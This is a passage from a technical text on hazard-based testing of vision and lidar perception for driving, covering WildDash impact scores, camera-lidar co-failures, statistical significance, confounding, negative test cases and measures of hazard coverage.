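A hazard test needs a valid result for each condition. For that purpose, Agnihotri and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. The squared correlation, which is the share of the differences between models that a straight line accounts for, is 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Part of the high average probably reflects general quality, since a better model tends to do better on any set of pictures.

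A corruption's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Frost, which overlays a photograph of ice crystals, predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for brightness is less surprising, because the standard corruption lightens pictures, while night darkens them. Artificial snow gave the best prediction even though it doesn't look like real snow to people, so a team can't judge a corruption's validity by eye either.

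A high correlation also does not measure how often a system fails. If every model lost 10 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could be perfect even though the real loss was three times as large as the loss in the artificial test.

The evidence for rendering is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared average errors in rendered and real hazard regions, and all but one of the correlations for shiny, transparent and plain surfaces were between 0.55 and 0.87. The exception, 0.16, came from comparing very plain rendered surfaces with those in KITTI, and it rose to 0.54 at medium severity. But they tested only five algorithms. With five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, so all of these correlations could be due to chance.

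Making artificial weather look like real weather is a sensible precaution. *CrowdCC*, the crowd-counting benchmark, measured two visual properties of real rain and two of real snow, and kept each artificial level between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. But it states that this doesn't check whether models rank in the same order in natural weather as in artificial weather.

A team can use artificial pictures to find the severity at which a system starts to fail, then confirm the result with fewer real ones. It should report the two results separately, as *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) does for questions about driving videos. If the results conflict, the real pictures count for more, provided their ground truth is sound.

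### When the hazard damages the ground truth

The condition under test can also degrade the ground truth. For example, KITTI's laser scanner left 63% of the pixels in the hazard regions without ground truth. Zhang and colleagues note that the missing areas include car windows.

Suppose a hazard region has 1,000 pixels, and 370 have ground truth. The system is wrong on 74 of these, so its reported error rate is 20%. The true rate could be anywhere from 7.4%, if the system was right on all of the other 630 pixels, to 70.4%, if it was wrong on all of them. For each hazard, a test report should therefore give the share of pixels with ground truth next to the error rate.

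Human annotators have a similar problem in thick fog, where they can label only what they can see. If they overlook a pedestrian, that pedestrian is missing from the ground truth. A system that also overlooks the pedestrian then loses no points, while a system that finds the pedestrian is marked down for a false detection. Annotators can use the frames before and after, or a clear picture of the same place, to label what is there. They should record separately whether a person could see each object in the test picture.

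Rendering avoids most of these problems, but not all. The game engine behind UnrealStereo didn't store the depth of transparent objects, so the group had to correct this before testing algorithms on those objects. Without the correction, an algorithm that correctly measured the distance to a glass door would have been marked wrong.

### Hazards that camera and lidar share

Lidar is not a good reference or backup for a camera if it fails under the same conditions. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues) extends CV-HAZOP to identify when both sensors fail.

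They kept the location "light sources" for the sun and street lamps and added a separate one, the emitter, for the laser. They also gave the receiver two new parameters: local registration, which joins the distances from one sweep of the laser, and global registration, which joins several sweeps using motion sensors or satellite positioning. Five experts then applied the guide words and agreed on 136 entries, each linked to an entry on the existing list for stereo vision. For example, stereo vision can't see a highly transparent object, and lidar measures the distance to whatever is behind it. Starting from the stereo list helped the experts find shared hazards, but probably made it easier to overlook ones that affect only lidar.

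The researchers examined about 41,000 frames from A2D2, Audi's driving dataset, to see how often the camera and lidar are both impaired on the road. The WildDash 2 detectors selected 3,455 frames in which the camera image appeared overexposed, underexposed or full of particles. People then checked the lidar data for each of these frames.

| Hazard in the camera image | Frames | False alarm | No lidar degradation | Low | High |
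|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Excluding false alarms, the lidar data were degraded in 68% of the particle frames but only 8% of the overexposed ones. Many particle frames show spray from cars on wet motorways, where lidar points were missing for both the road and the vehicles. Lidar would therefore be a poor reference or backup in those conditions.

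The overexposure result offers limited reassurance because most of these frames show a bright sky without the sun in direct view, and a laser gets no reflection from the sky. The underexposed frames show dark objects in daylight, because A2D2 has no night scenes. Annotators chose the lower severity when they disagreed, and Audi had already cleaned the lidar data, so the table may omit some degradation.

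Frames were chosen for human review from the camera images alone, so the selection could not find scenes with a perfect photograph and a useless lidar scan. The table also cannot show whether the two sensors fail together more often than chance would predict, because that requires knowing how often the lidar is degraded when the camera image is good.

A random check of the roughly 37,500 rejected frames would help estimate how many severe lidar failures they contain. Even if people found none in a sample of 299, the rate could still be almost 1%, or about 375 frames, which is more than the 199 severe cases in the whole table.

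### Staging hazards in a laboratory

Zendel and colleagues also staged some of the lidar hazards in a dark room. They placed test objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar released in 2019, scanned each for eight seconds and compared the results with those for a matte reference surface. The lidar's manual gave a minimum distance of one metre, but they found errors even on a flat surface at distances of up to 2.2 metres.

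In the table, density is the number of measured points divided by the number for the reference surface. Outliers are points too far from the object's true surface, and the offset is the average distance of all points from it. Performance counted as acceptable if the density was above 0.9, outliers were below 10% and the offset was below 1 cm. An angle of 90° means the laser hit the surface head-on.

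| Test | Angle | Density | Outliers | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retro-reflectors | 90° | 0.10 | 12% | 0.3 cm |
| Retro-reflectors | 45° | 0.89 | 75% | 1.5 cm |
| Shiny plastic box | 90° | 0.70 | 1% | 0.2 cm |
| Glass jug | 90° | 0.23 | 99% | 170 cm |
| Empty acrylic stand | 74.5° | 0.05 | 100% | 185 cm |
| Acrylic stand holding paper | 74.5° | 1.00 | 0% | 0.1 cm |
| Very black paint | 90° | 1.00 | 91% | 2.2 cm |
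| Very black paint | 45° | 1.00 | 43% | 1.0 cm |
| Ordinary black spray | 90° | 1.00 | 0% | 0.2 cm |
| Ordinary black spray | 45° | 1.00 | 53% | 0.5 cm |
| Reference surface lit by infrared lamps | 90° | 1.00 | 0% | 0.0 cm |
| Lamps facing the lidar: board behind them | Direct | 0.91 | 11% | 0.1 cm |
| Lamps facing the lidar: the lamps themselves | Direct | 0.57 | 47% | 0.5 cm |

A lidar can put points in the wrong place as well as miss them. The very black paint returned as many points as the reference surface, but 91% of them were in the wrong place. The lidar mostly measured the wall behind the glass jug and the empty acrylic stand. Software that checks only whether enough points have arrived would detect the failure with the glass but not the one with the paint.

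The lamps produced more than four times the lidar's own power at its wavelength. They had no visible effect on the data when they lit the object, but left gaps in it when they pointed at the sensor. A test plan should therefore treat a sunlit wall and a low sun straight ahead as different hazards, even though both overexpose the camera image.

Errors of about two centimetres hardly matter for braking, but the effect of dark surfaces may be larger on the road than in the laboratory. Light returning from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so a black car returns 1/400 as much light at 50 metres as at 2.5 metres. A team can repeat the test on a closed track, and should measure the objects' positions before adding the black paint, lamps or spray.

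## Scoring performance hazard by hazard

Once every test image has a label for each hazard and its severity, testers can score the foggy, dark or overexposed images separately. This gives them a profile with a score for each hazard instead of one average. A low score can be due to the hazard, but also to chance or to something else those images have in common.

### The WildDash baselines

Zendel and colleagues trained three versions of the same segmentation network. The first used the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The second used a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street scenes from around the world, and the third used all 18,000 public Mapillary training images. The table gives each version's mean IoU in per cent.

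| Training data | Cityscapes | Mapillary | WildDash, hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Part of Mapillary | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 |
| All public Mapillary data | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

The network trained on Cityscapes loses three-quarters of its score on WildDash. Hazards can't be the only reason, because its score already drops to 30.3 on Mapillary, where most images show clear weather in daylight. Both datasets include countries and cameras that Cityscapes lacks. Training on the same number of Mapillary images instead adds 12 points on WildDash, while using six times as many adds only another 2.4. For this 2018 network, variety in the training data mattered more than quantity.

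### The impact score

To find out which hazards lower the score, the group divided the WildDash images by severity for each hazard and calculated the mean IoU of each group. They then reduced the three values to one number:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

An impact of 0 means no loss, and 0.5 means the hazard halves the score. The low group appears twice because it contains borderline images, which may or may not affect the network. For overexposure, the worst hazard, the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. The table shows the results for the network trained on all public Mapillary data. The last column is a simpler measure that ignores the low group and can be negative.

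| Hazard | None | Low | High | Impact | 1 − high/none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Coverage | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
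| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The 2018 paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" swapped. In that form, overexposure would have an impact of zero and occlusion would be the worst hazard, at 0.18. The version above reproduces all ten published values to within rounding. It also agrees with the formula on the WildDash website, which subtracts 1 from the ratio and so gives losses as negative percentages. The paper also lists blur as a high-impact hazard, although its table gives blur an impact of 0.08.

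### Why the impact is never negative

Occlusion has a positive impact even though images without it scored worse than images with it. The formula can't give a negative impact because its ratio is at most 1. The smaller of "low" and "high" can't exceed "low", and the larger of "none" and "low" can't be less than "low". The impact is zero only if the score stays the same or rises at each step from none to low to high.

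If a hazard has no effect and the three scores differ only by chance, all six orders of the scores are equally likely, and five of them produce a positive impact. If each score varies randomly around 30 with a standard deviation of s = 3 points, the numerator and denominator differ by 2s/√π, or 3.4 points, on average, which gives an impact of about 0.11. Four of the ten published impacts are lower than that.

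A team should report the signed change as well, because a negative value is a warning that the groups differ in some other way. For occlusion, WildDash scores only people and vehicles, and ignores the largest person or vehicle in each image because it is usually the object in front. In images without occlusion, this exclusion may leave mainly small, distant objects, which are harder to segment.

### Separating an effect from chance

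A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. If image scores have a standard deviation s, and the groups without and with the hazard contain n₀ and n₁ images, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages is roughly

difference ± 1.96 × √(s²/n₀ + s²/n₁)

With s = 12 points, 100 images without the hazard and 20 with a severe case of it, the margin is 5.8 points. If every WildDash hazard had groups of this size, only overexposure (a loss of 15.2 points), underexposure (10.7) and the visible bonnet (10.5) would have a clear effect. The next largest loss, 4.6 points for distortion, is below the margin.

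The formula requires a score for each image, but many benchmarks calculate IoU from the pooled pixels of all images. Suppose a system finds 9,000 of a nearby person's 10,000 pixels in one image and none of a distant person's 100 pixels in another, with no false detections. The pooled IoU is 9,000/10,100, or 0.89, while the average over the two images is 0.45. WildDash now scores each frame and averages the scores, because each frame counts as a separate test case.

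If a team has to keep a pooled score, it can use the bootstrap instead. A program draws images at random from each group, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has drawn as many as the group contains. It recalculates the difference, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several frames come from one video, the program has to draw whole videos.

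For WildDash 2, Zendel and colleagues added the Mann–Whitney U significance test. It ranks the frames of two groups together by score and checks whether one group ranks lower than chance would explain. It works with groups of different sizes and doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve.

The scores are for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual people and vehicles. A predicted segment matches a true one of the same class if their IoU exceeds 0.5. Panoptic quality (PQ) is then

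PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all matches) / (matches + ½ false segments + ½ missed segments)

Eight matches with an average IoU of 0.8, two false segments and four missed segments give a PQ of 6.4/11, or 58%. The table compares a network trained on Mapillary with the same network after further training on a mix of Mapillary and WildDash 2 images. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Hazard | Impact, Mapillary only | p | Impact, mixed training | p |
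|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | −46.6% | 0.0002 | −21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Particles | −30.0% | 0.0007 | −14.8% | 0.0595 |
| Windscreen | −28.7% | 0.0015 | −26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | 0.0003 | −11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Blur | −22.6% | 0.0028 | −15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Overexposure | −15.7% | 0.0060 | −6.7% | 0.0595 |
| Variations | −12.3% | 0.1502 | −6.1% | 0.1115 |
| Hood | −8.8% | 0.0694 | −6.3% | 0.0191 |
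| Occlusion | −3.3% | 0.0202 | −2.6% | 0.1165 |
| Distortion | 0.0% | 0.0967 | 0.0% | 0.0914 |

A p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the effect. Occlusion lowers the first network's performance by only 3.3%, but the drop is significant because 41% of WildDash 2 frames show a severe case. The 12.3% drop for unusual objects isn't significant, because only 0.5% of frames show a severe case.

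Zendel and colleagues interpret the higher p-values after mixed training as a sign that the second network handles hard images better. The smaller impacts support this, but the p-values alone don't. Blur had a loss of 15.5% and a p-value of 0.0588, so it could still be a serious problem even though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. A confidence interval for the loss would show this directly.

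The leaderboard also suggests that some impacts are mostly noise. In April 2026, the panoptic leaderboard had three entries:

| Entry | PQ, ordinary images | PQ, negative cases | Particles | Windscreen | Underexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seamseg_rvcsubset | 32.4% | 15.1% | −22% | −39% | −24% |
| seamseg_mvd_ps | 32.1% | 13.4% | −42% | −39% | −28% |
| EffPS_b1bs4_RVC | 28.2% | 11.2% | −29% | −33% | −20% |

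WildDash's *Algorithm Details* lists the leading entry as a baseline that Zendel trained himself, and WildDash lists the second as another of his, so the leaderboard doesn't show what the best current systems can do. The two baselines use the same method with networks of different depth, trained on relabelled Mapillary images. Their overall scores are almost equal, but the impact of particles is 22% for one and 42% for the other. Severe particles appear in 1.9% of WildDash 2 frames. At that rate, about 12 of the 632 ordinary benchmark images would contain them, so a few images could account for most of the gap.

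### When hazards occur together

More images reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if a hazard usually appears together with something else that makes images hard. Statisticians call this confounding. In the following invented example, rain has no effect at all:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 27 of 30 images passed | 72 of 80 images passed |
| Night | 42 of 70 images passed | 12 of 20 images passed |
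| All | 69% | 84% |

The system passes 90% of the daytime images and 60% of the night images, whether it rains or not. Rain seems to lower the pass rate by 15 points because most of the rainy images were taken at night.

WildDash may have the same problem. The network scored only 19.6 in tunnels, which Zendel and colleagues attribute to poor light, uniform surfaces and the small number of tunnels in the training data. Because tunnel images are often dark, part of the loss for underexposure could come from the tunnels' bare walls. The impact of 0.32 for a visible bonnet is also suspicious, since a bonnet covers only the bottom of the picture. The network may label the bonnet as another car, or the cameras that film it may be worse in other ways.

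The best remedy is to compare images that differ in only one hazard. To test the effect of the bonnet, a team can crop it out of the same pictures and score the remaining area before and after. If the loss disappears, the bonnet caused it; otherwise, the cause lies in the cameras or the scenes. To test fog or darkness, the team can render images, corrupt existing ones, or photograph the same street with and without the hazard.

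Matching also reduces noise. With two unmatched groups of 20 images each and a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference in mean scores is about 7.4 points. With 20 matched pairs whose scores have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 3.3 points.

If the images already exist and the team can't match them, it can use regression, which estimates the effects of several hazards at the same time:

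score = a + b × rain + c × night + d × rain × night

"Rain" and "night" are 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it isn't. The program chooses the values of a, b, c and d that fit the image scores best. In the example it finds a = 90, b = 0, c = −30 and d = 0, so night accounts for the whole loss. A negative d would mean that rain and night together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

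Regression can't separate hazards that always occur together. In a model without the combined term, the uncertainty of b grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between rain and night. The factor is 1.16 in the example, but 3.2 when r is 0.95. The model also needs enough images. Ten hazards at three levels each require 20 coefficients even without combined terms, so the 141 ordinary images in the first WildDash benchmark provide about seven per coefficient. A test set that combines the hazards evenly, as a covering array does, makes this analysis much more reliable.

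### Scoring the negative test cases

Many benchmarks simply leave out regions with no valid label, so a negative test case such as the aquarium would not count at all. The 15 negative cases in the first version of WildDash consist of three groups of five:

- **Altered street scenes**, such as one with inverted colours and one cut up and rearranged
- **Noise and blank images**, such as a black picture containing an error message
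- **Unrelated subjects**, such as an anthill, an indoor group photo and a toy street

WildDash accepts either "invalid" or a legitimate label for each pixel, so a system can label part of an image and reject the rest.

The three baseline networks scored 7.2, 12.9 and 27.4 on the negative cases, in the same order as in the first table. The extra Mapillary images more than doubled this score, although they added only 2.4 points on the ordinary images. There are only 15 negative images, so two or three of them could account for the increase. Zendel and colleagues trained the networks only on the evaluated labels, so the networks probably earned most of their points from legitimate labels. The networks were less confident on altered and unrelated images, which suggests that discarding low-confidence labels could remove some of the wrong ones.

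In WildDash 2, 144 of the 776 benchmark images are negative cases, including drone footage, abstract paintings of traffic and an indoor volleyball match. Zendel and colleagues count areas the system marks as invalid as correct, and for people and vehicles, they keep a predicted object if it matches a real one. The network trained only on Mapillary had a panoptic quality of 17.1% on the negative cases, and mixed training raised this to 21.1%.

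Without negative cases, a system gains nothing by marking pixels as invalid, because that label is always wrong on ordinary images and a guess is sometimes right. WildDash weights negative cases at 18.6% of its overall average, to match their share of the images. Suppose a system can't tell the two kinds of image apart, every guess on a negative case is wrong, and the score is the share of correct pixels. Marking a pixel as invalid then scores 0.186 on average, and guessing scores 0.814p, where p is the chance that the guess is right on an ordinary image. Guessing therefore scores higher whenever p is above 23%.

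A car maker would probably want its system to refuse much sooner than that, so it should set its own weights according to how serious each error is. It should also report both scores, because a system that labels everything as invalid gets a perfect score on the negative cases and zero on the rest. As a quick fix for networks without an "invalid" class, WildDash suggests labelling a pixel as invalid if the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold. This works only if the network becomes less confident on unfamiliar input, and the mattress example showed that it may not.

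### Does a target met in clear weather hold in rain?

A team may choose such a threshold on ordinary images and assume it also works in rain or at long range. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this assumption for detectors that find cars in lidar data. Each detector combined four separately trained networks and rejected a detection if their estimates of the car's position and size differed too much, or if their confidence scores for the car's presence were too low.

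The target was a limit on the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung chose a threshold that met the limit in one condition, then used it unchanged in another. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for that share in the second condition. The target held if the whole interval was within the limit and failed if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise the result was undetermined.

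The researchers compared near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and the KITTI and nuScenes datasets, using five random divisions of the data. When they treated every frame as independent, they could decide 168 of the 240 cases. With a limit of 1%, the target failed in all five divisions only when they transferred a threshold from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector. With a limit of 10%, which they included only to explore the method, transfers to far cars and to rain failed in at least four divisions.

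Frames from one recording aren't independent, so the study also counted whole recordings. With that count, it could decide only five of the 240 cases, and no transfer failed. At a limit of 1%, a team needs at least 299 independent recordings per condition to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, and only 24 of them show rain in daylight. The study therefore shows that two of the best-known driving datasets are too small to establish whether the targets fail in rain.

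Even when a transferred threshold met the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as free of errors, so a detector can meet the target by rejecting nearly all detections. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

AUROC, a common measure of the quality of uncertainty estimates, failed to reveal a problem in rain. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher estimated uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

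| Change of condition | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones went from 9% to 17%. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of all detections that are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the correct detections and 10% of the wrong ones in both conditions. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, 3.3 of the 56.9 accepted ones are wrong, or 5.8%. If 42 are wrong, 4.2 of the 50.6 accepted ones are wrong, or 8.3%.

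The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so Patel and Jung don't claim that rain caused the change.

### From hazard scores to system risk

To estimate how often a system will fail on the road, a team has to weight the failure rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs. If the conditions don't overlap, the overall failure rate is

R = Σ πᵢ × rᵢ

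where πᵢ is the share of driving in condition i and rᵢ is the failure rate there. Suppose ordinary conditions make up 95% of driving with a failure rate of 0.1%, rain 4.5% with a rate of 1%, and low sun 0.5% with a rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.19%, and low sun accounts for about a quarter of it. WildDash's hazard groups do overlap, since an image can be both dark and rainy, so a team has to define separate conditions, such as "dark and dry" and "dark and rainy", before adding them up.

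If the system meets a limit in every condition, it also meets that limit for any mixture of the conditions. This is useful when nobody knows how often each condition occurs, but it depends on the test images for each condition resembling those the system will process in use.

The failure of one image isn't the failure of a whole system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the difference for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the vision component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

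P = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. P reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit for each image at 10% to leave a margin. A network that misses one sign in ten images sounds poor, but with independent images the system would fail in only about 0.5 of 10,000 operations.

The result depends heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next, but a hazard such as low sun usually affects all 12 images. Suppose the network misses the sign in 5% of images in normal light and 60% in low sun, and that the sun is low in one of every 100 operations. Its average miss rate is 5.6%, well within Pai's limit. But in low sun it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images about 67% of the time. The overall failure rate is therefore about 67 in 10,000, more than 30 times what the safety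 assessment allows.

Scoring each hazard separately lets a team set a failure limit for low sun. If the sun is low in one of 100 operations and failures in normal light are negligible, the system can be allowed to fail in at most 2% of low-sun operations. By the same formula, the network can be allowed to miss the sign in about 26% of low-sun images. This limit still assumes that the images within one approach are independent, so the team should also test complete approaches into the sun and count how many end without a warning.

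## Checking whether the benchmark contains every known hazard

A team can score only the hazards that appear in its test set. If no image shows a dirty lens, the results have no entry for dirty lenses, and a reader could easily assume that the system copes with them. The team therefore has to compare the test set with the hazard list. **Hazard coverage** is the result of this comparison:

coverage = relevant hazards with at least one suitable image / all relevant hazards

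In their stereo experiment, Zendel and colleagues searched three public datasets for the 289 relevant entries that remained after filtering.

| Dataset | Hazards found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 76 | 26% |

Even if no hazard appeared in more than one dataset, the three together would contain only 167 of the 289 relevant hazards, so at least 122 (42%) were missing from all of them. The percentages leave out the 106 entries that the experts couldn't judge from the images. If all of those were relevant and missing from KITTI, its coverage would fall to 76 of 395, or 19%.

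### Five stereo datasets and their gaps

In the 2017 comparison, Zendel and colleagues repeated the search with more datasets and the reworded list of 117 stereo hazards. An analyst first looked through each dataset for recurring themes and striking scenes, such as visible lamps or large reflections. The analyst then searched for an image for each entry on the list. The image had to meet every condition in the entry and have valid ground truth where the hazard appeared. If several images qualified, the analyst preferred one that showed no other hazard, because a failure on that image would be easier to explain.

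| Dataset | Image pairs with ground truth | Hazards found, of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Middlebury, all editions | 63 | 14 |
| KITTI, 2012 and 2015 | 394 | 14 |
| HCI Training | 1,023 | 16 |
| Sintel | 1,064 | 16 |
| Freiburg | 35,454 | 16 |

Datasets with more images did not consistently contain more hazards. Middlebury contained as many hazards as KITTI with about a sixth of the images, and Freiburg contained only as many as Sintel despite having 33 times as many images, although the analysts left out one chaotic part of Freiburg. Combining datasets helped much more. The five together contained 48 different hazards, or 41% of the list, which is three times as many as any one of them.

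Another 50 hazards appeared in none of the five. The remaining 19 presumably appeared only in images that the analysts excluded because the ground truth was missing, the affected area was too small or the experts disagreed.

Zendel and colleagues published 32 of the missing cases as suggestions for new datasets. Half are negative test cases, and the rest are border cases, which are unusual but should still produce a meaningful answer. The last column of the table lists suggested ways to obtain some of the 32 cases.

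| Entry | Missing case | Type | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Regularly spaced lamps lie on one epipolar line | Border | Photograph street lamps at night |
| 754 | A prominent rainbow | Border | Search existing footage |
| 926 | Both lenses are dirty, but in different places | Border | Put dirt on the lenses |
| 719 | The camera stands between two parallel mirrors | Negative | Stage the scene |
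| 790 | Both cameras deliver the same picture | Negative | Copy one image file |
| 1094 | One camera is slightly out of focus | Negative | Adjust one lens |
| 1261 | One camera delivers a negative image | Negative | Invert one image |

Twelve of the 16 negative cases concern faults in the cameras or their images. Dataset makers probably discard such recordings as spoiled, but a team can produce several of these faults with a few lines of code. In entry 790, the left and right images are identical, so every point matches perfectly with a disparity of zero, which in stereo vision means it is infinitely far away. A car that relied on this result would detect nothing close enough to brake for.

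### What the percentage hides

A hazard counts as covered as soon as one image shows it. If a system fails on 30% of images with a certain hazard, it still has a 70% chance of passing a test with one such image. The coverage figure becomes more informative if the team also states how many hazards have at least k images. Suppose a test set contains ten relevant hazards in the following numbers of independent images:

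400, 350, 120, 40, 12, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0

Coverage is 90% with a minimum of one image, 50% with a minimum of ten, and 20% with a minimum of 299, the number calculated earlier for showing a failure rate below 1%.

A small test set can still help compare algorithms. Zendel and colleagues calculated average errors on 13 hazard images from Sintel and on 13 random ones, and the hazard images distinguished between the algorithms about as well as the random ones did. Unlike the random images, the hazard images also indicate why an algorithm failed. But 13 images are far too few to measure how often any hazard causes a failure.

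Simple coverage also gives every hazard the same weight. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, take up a suggestion from the CV-HAZOP paper to weight hazards by how critical they are:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of hazard i, and cᵢ is 1 if the test set contains it and 0 if not. Suppose a list has 95 minor hazards with a weight of 1 and five critical ones with a weight of 10. A test set that contains all the minor hazards but none of the critical ones has a simple coverage of 95% but a weighted coverage of 95/145, or about 66%.

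The weights are hard to choose because the importance of an error depends on the situation. Kuwajima and colleagues at the car supplier Denso point out that missing a pedestrian may matter most on a city street by day, while missing a vehicle may matter most on a motorway at night. A team should publish the unweighted figure next to the weighted one, so that nobody can improve the result just by changing the weights.

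Merging entries can also change the coverage figure. If a test set has fog but no snow, it covers 50% of those two hazards, but merging them into "particles" raises the figure to 100%. WildDash 2 contains severe cases of all ten of its hazard clusters, so its coverage by cluster is 100%, even though only 0.1% of its frames show severe lens distortion.

Merging duplicates can also lower coverage. Suppose a list has ten entries and the benchmark covers four, all describing the same hazard. Merging those four leaves seven entries with one covered, so coverage drops from 40% to 14%. KITTI's coverage fell from 26% in 2015 to 12% in 2017, even though the 2017 comparison added a newer edition of the dataset. The 2017 list was shorter, with fewer duplicates and stricter wording. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same list and the same rules for accepting an image.

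### Can the list define a complete test?

Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that including every CV-HAZOP entry could serve as a coverage criterion for test data. The list had 1,469 entries at the time. The criterion is practical because a customer and a supplier can agree on it before development starts. Kuwajima and colleagues want the test data specification to stand in for the written requirements that a learned model lacks.

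They also describe the main obstacle to such a criterion, which is that there are countless kinds of roads, traffic lights and road users. Nobody can precisely define all the pedestrians that an emergency braking system should recognise, because pedestrians may be old or young, and carry bags or umbrellas. The world also changes after the team has finished its test set, so a list that was adequate when the car went on sale may not be five years later.

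Combinations of entries make full coverage even harder. The 1,469 entries form 1,078,246 pairs, and a test set can include every entry without including most of the pairs. Covering arrays reduce the number of images needed to cover the pairs, but only for the factors the team has listed.

The criterion is still useful if the team states clearly what it means. Full coverage shows that the benchmark contains every hazard on the list. The team needs different evidence to judge whether the list is good enough.

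### Estimating how many hazards the list lacks

The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. In the earlier example, one analyst found 60 hazards, another found 50, and 30 were on both lists. This suggested a total of 100, with 20 missing from the merged list of 80. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The estimate of 20 has a wide margin of error. A common version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, is

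N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of shared entries. Its variance is approximately

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

For lists of 60 and 50 hazards with 30 in common, the estimated total, N, is about 99, with a standard deviation of 7.8. The 95% interval runs from about 84 to 115. The two lists together contain 80 distinct hazards, so between 4 and 35 could be missing even if all the assumptions hold.

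The method assumes that the two teams work independently, that all hazards are equally easy to find, that both teams study the same system under the same conditions, and that someone can reliably tell when two entries describe the same hazard.

Shared training makes the estimate too low, as the earlier example showed. The estimate is also too low when some hazards are harder to find than others, even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 60 easy hazards and a 20% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. On average, each team lists 60 hazards, about 41 of which are on both lists, so the merged list has about 79. The formula gives a total of about 88, which implies that nine are missing. In fact, about 41 are missing, and most of those are hard ones.

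Mistakes in matching usually raise the estimate. If the teams describe five of the 30 shared hazards so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 25 and the simple estimate rises from 100 to 120. A third person should therefore match the entries by what a test image would have to show, not by their wording.

A team with a system already in use can estimate something else from its failure reports, which is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Suppose it has sorted 500 failures by cause, and 12 of them have a cause that occurred only once. The **Good–Turing estimate** is

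chance of a new kind ≈ failures of a kind seen once / all failures = 12/500 = 2.4%

This works because a report picked at random from the 500 can stand in for the next failure. It would be a new kind of failure compared with the other 499 only if none of them had the same cause, which is true of 12 reports. Because 12 is a small count, the true chance that the next failure is of a new kind could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

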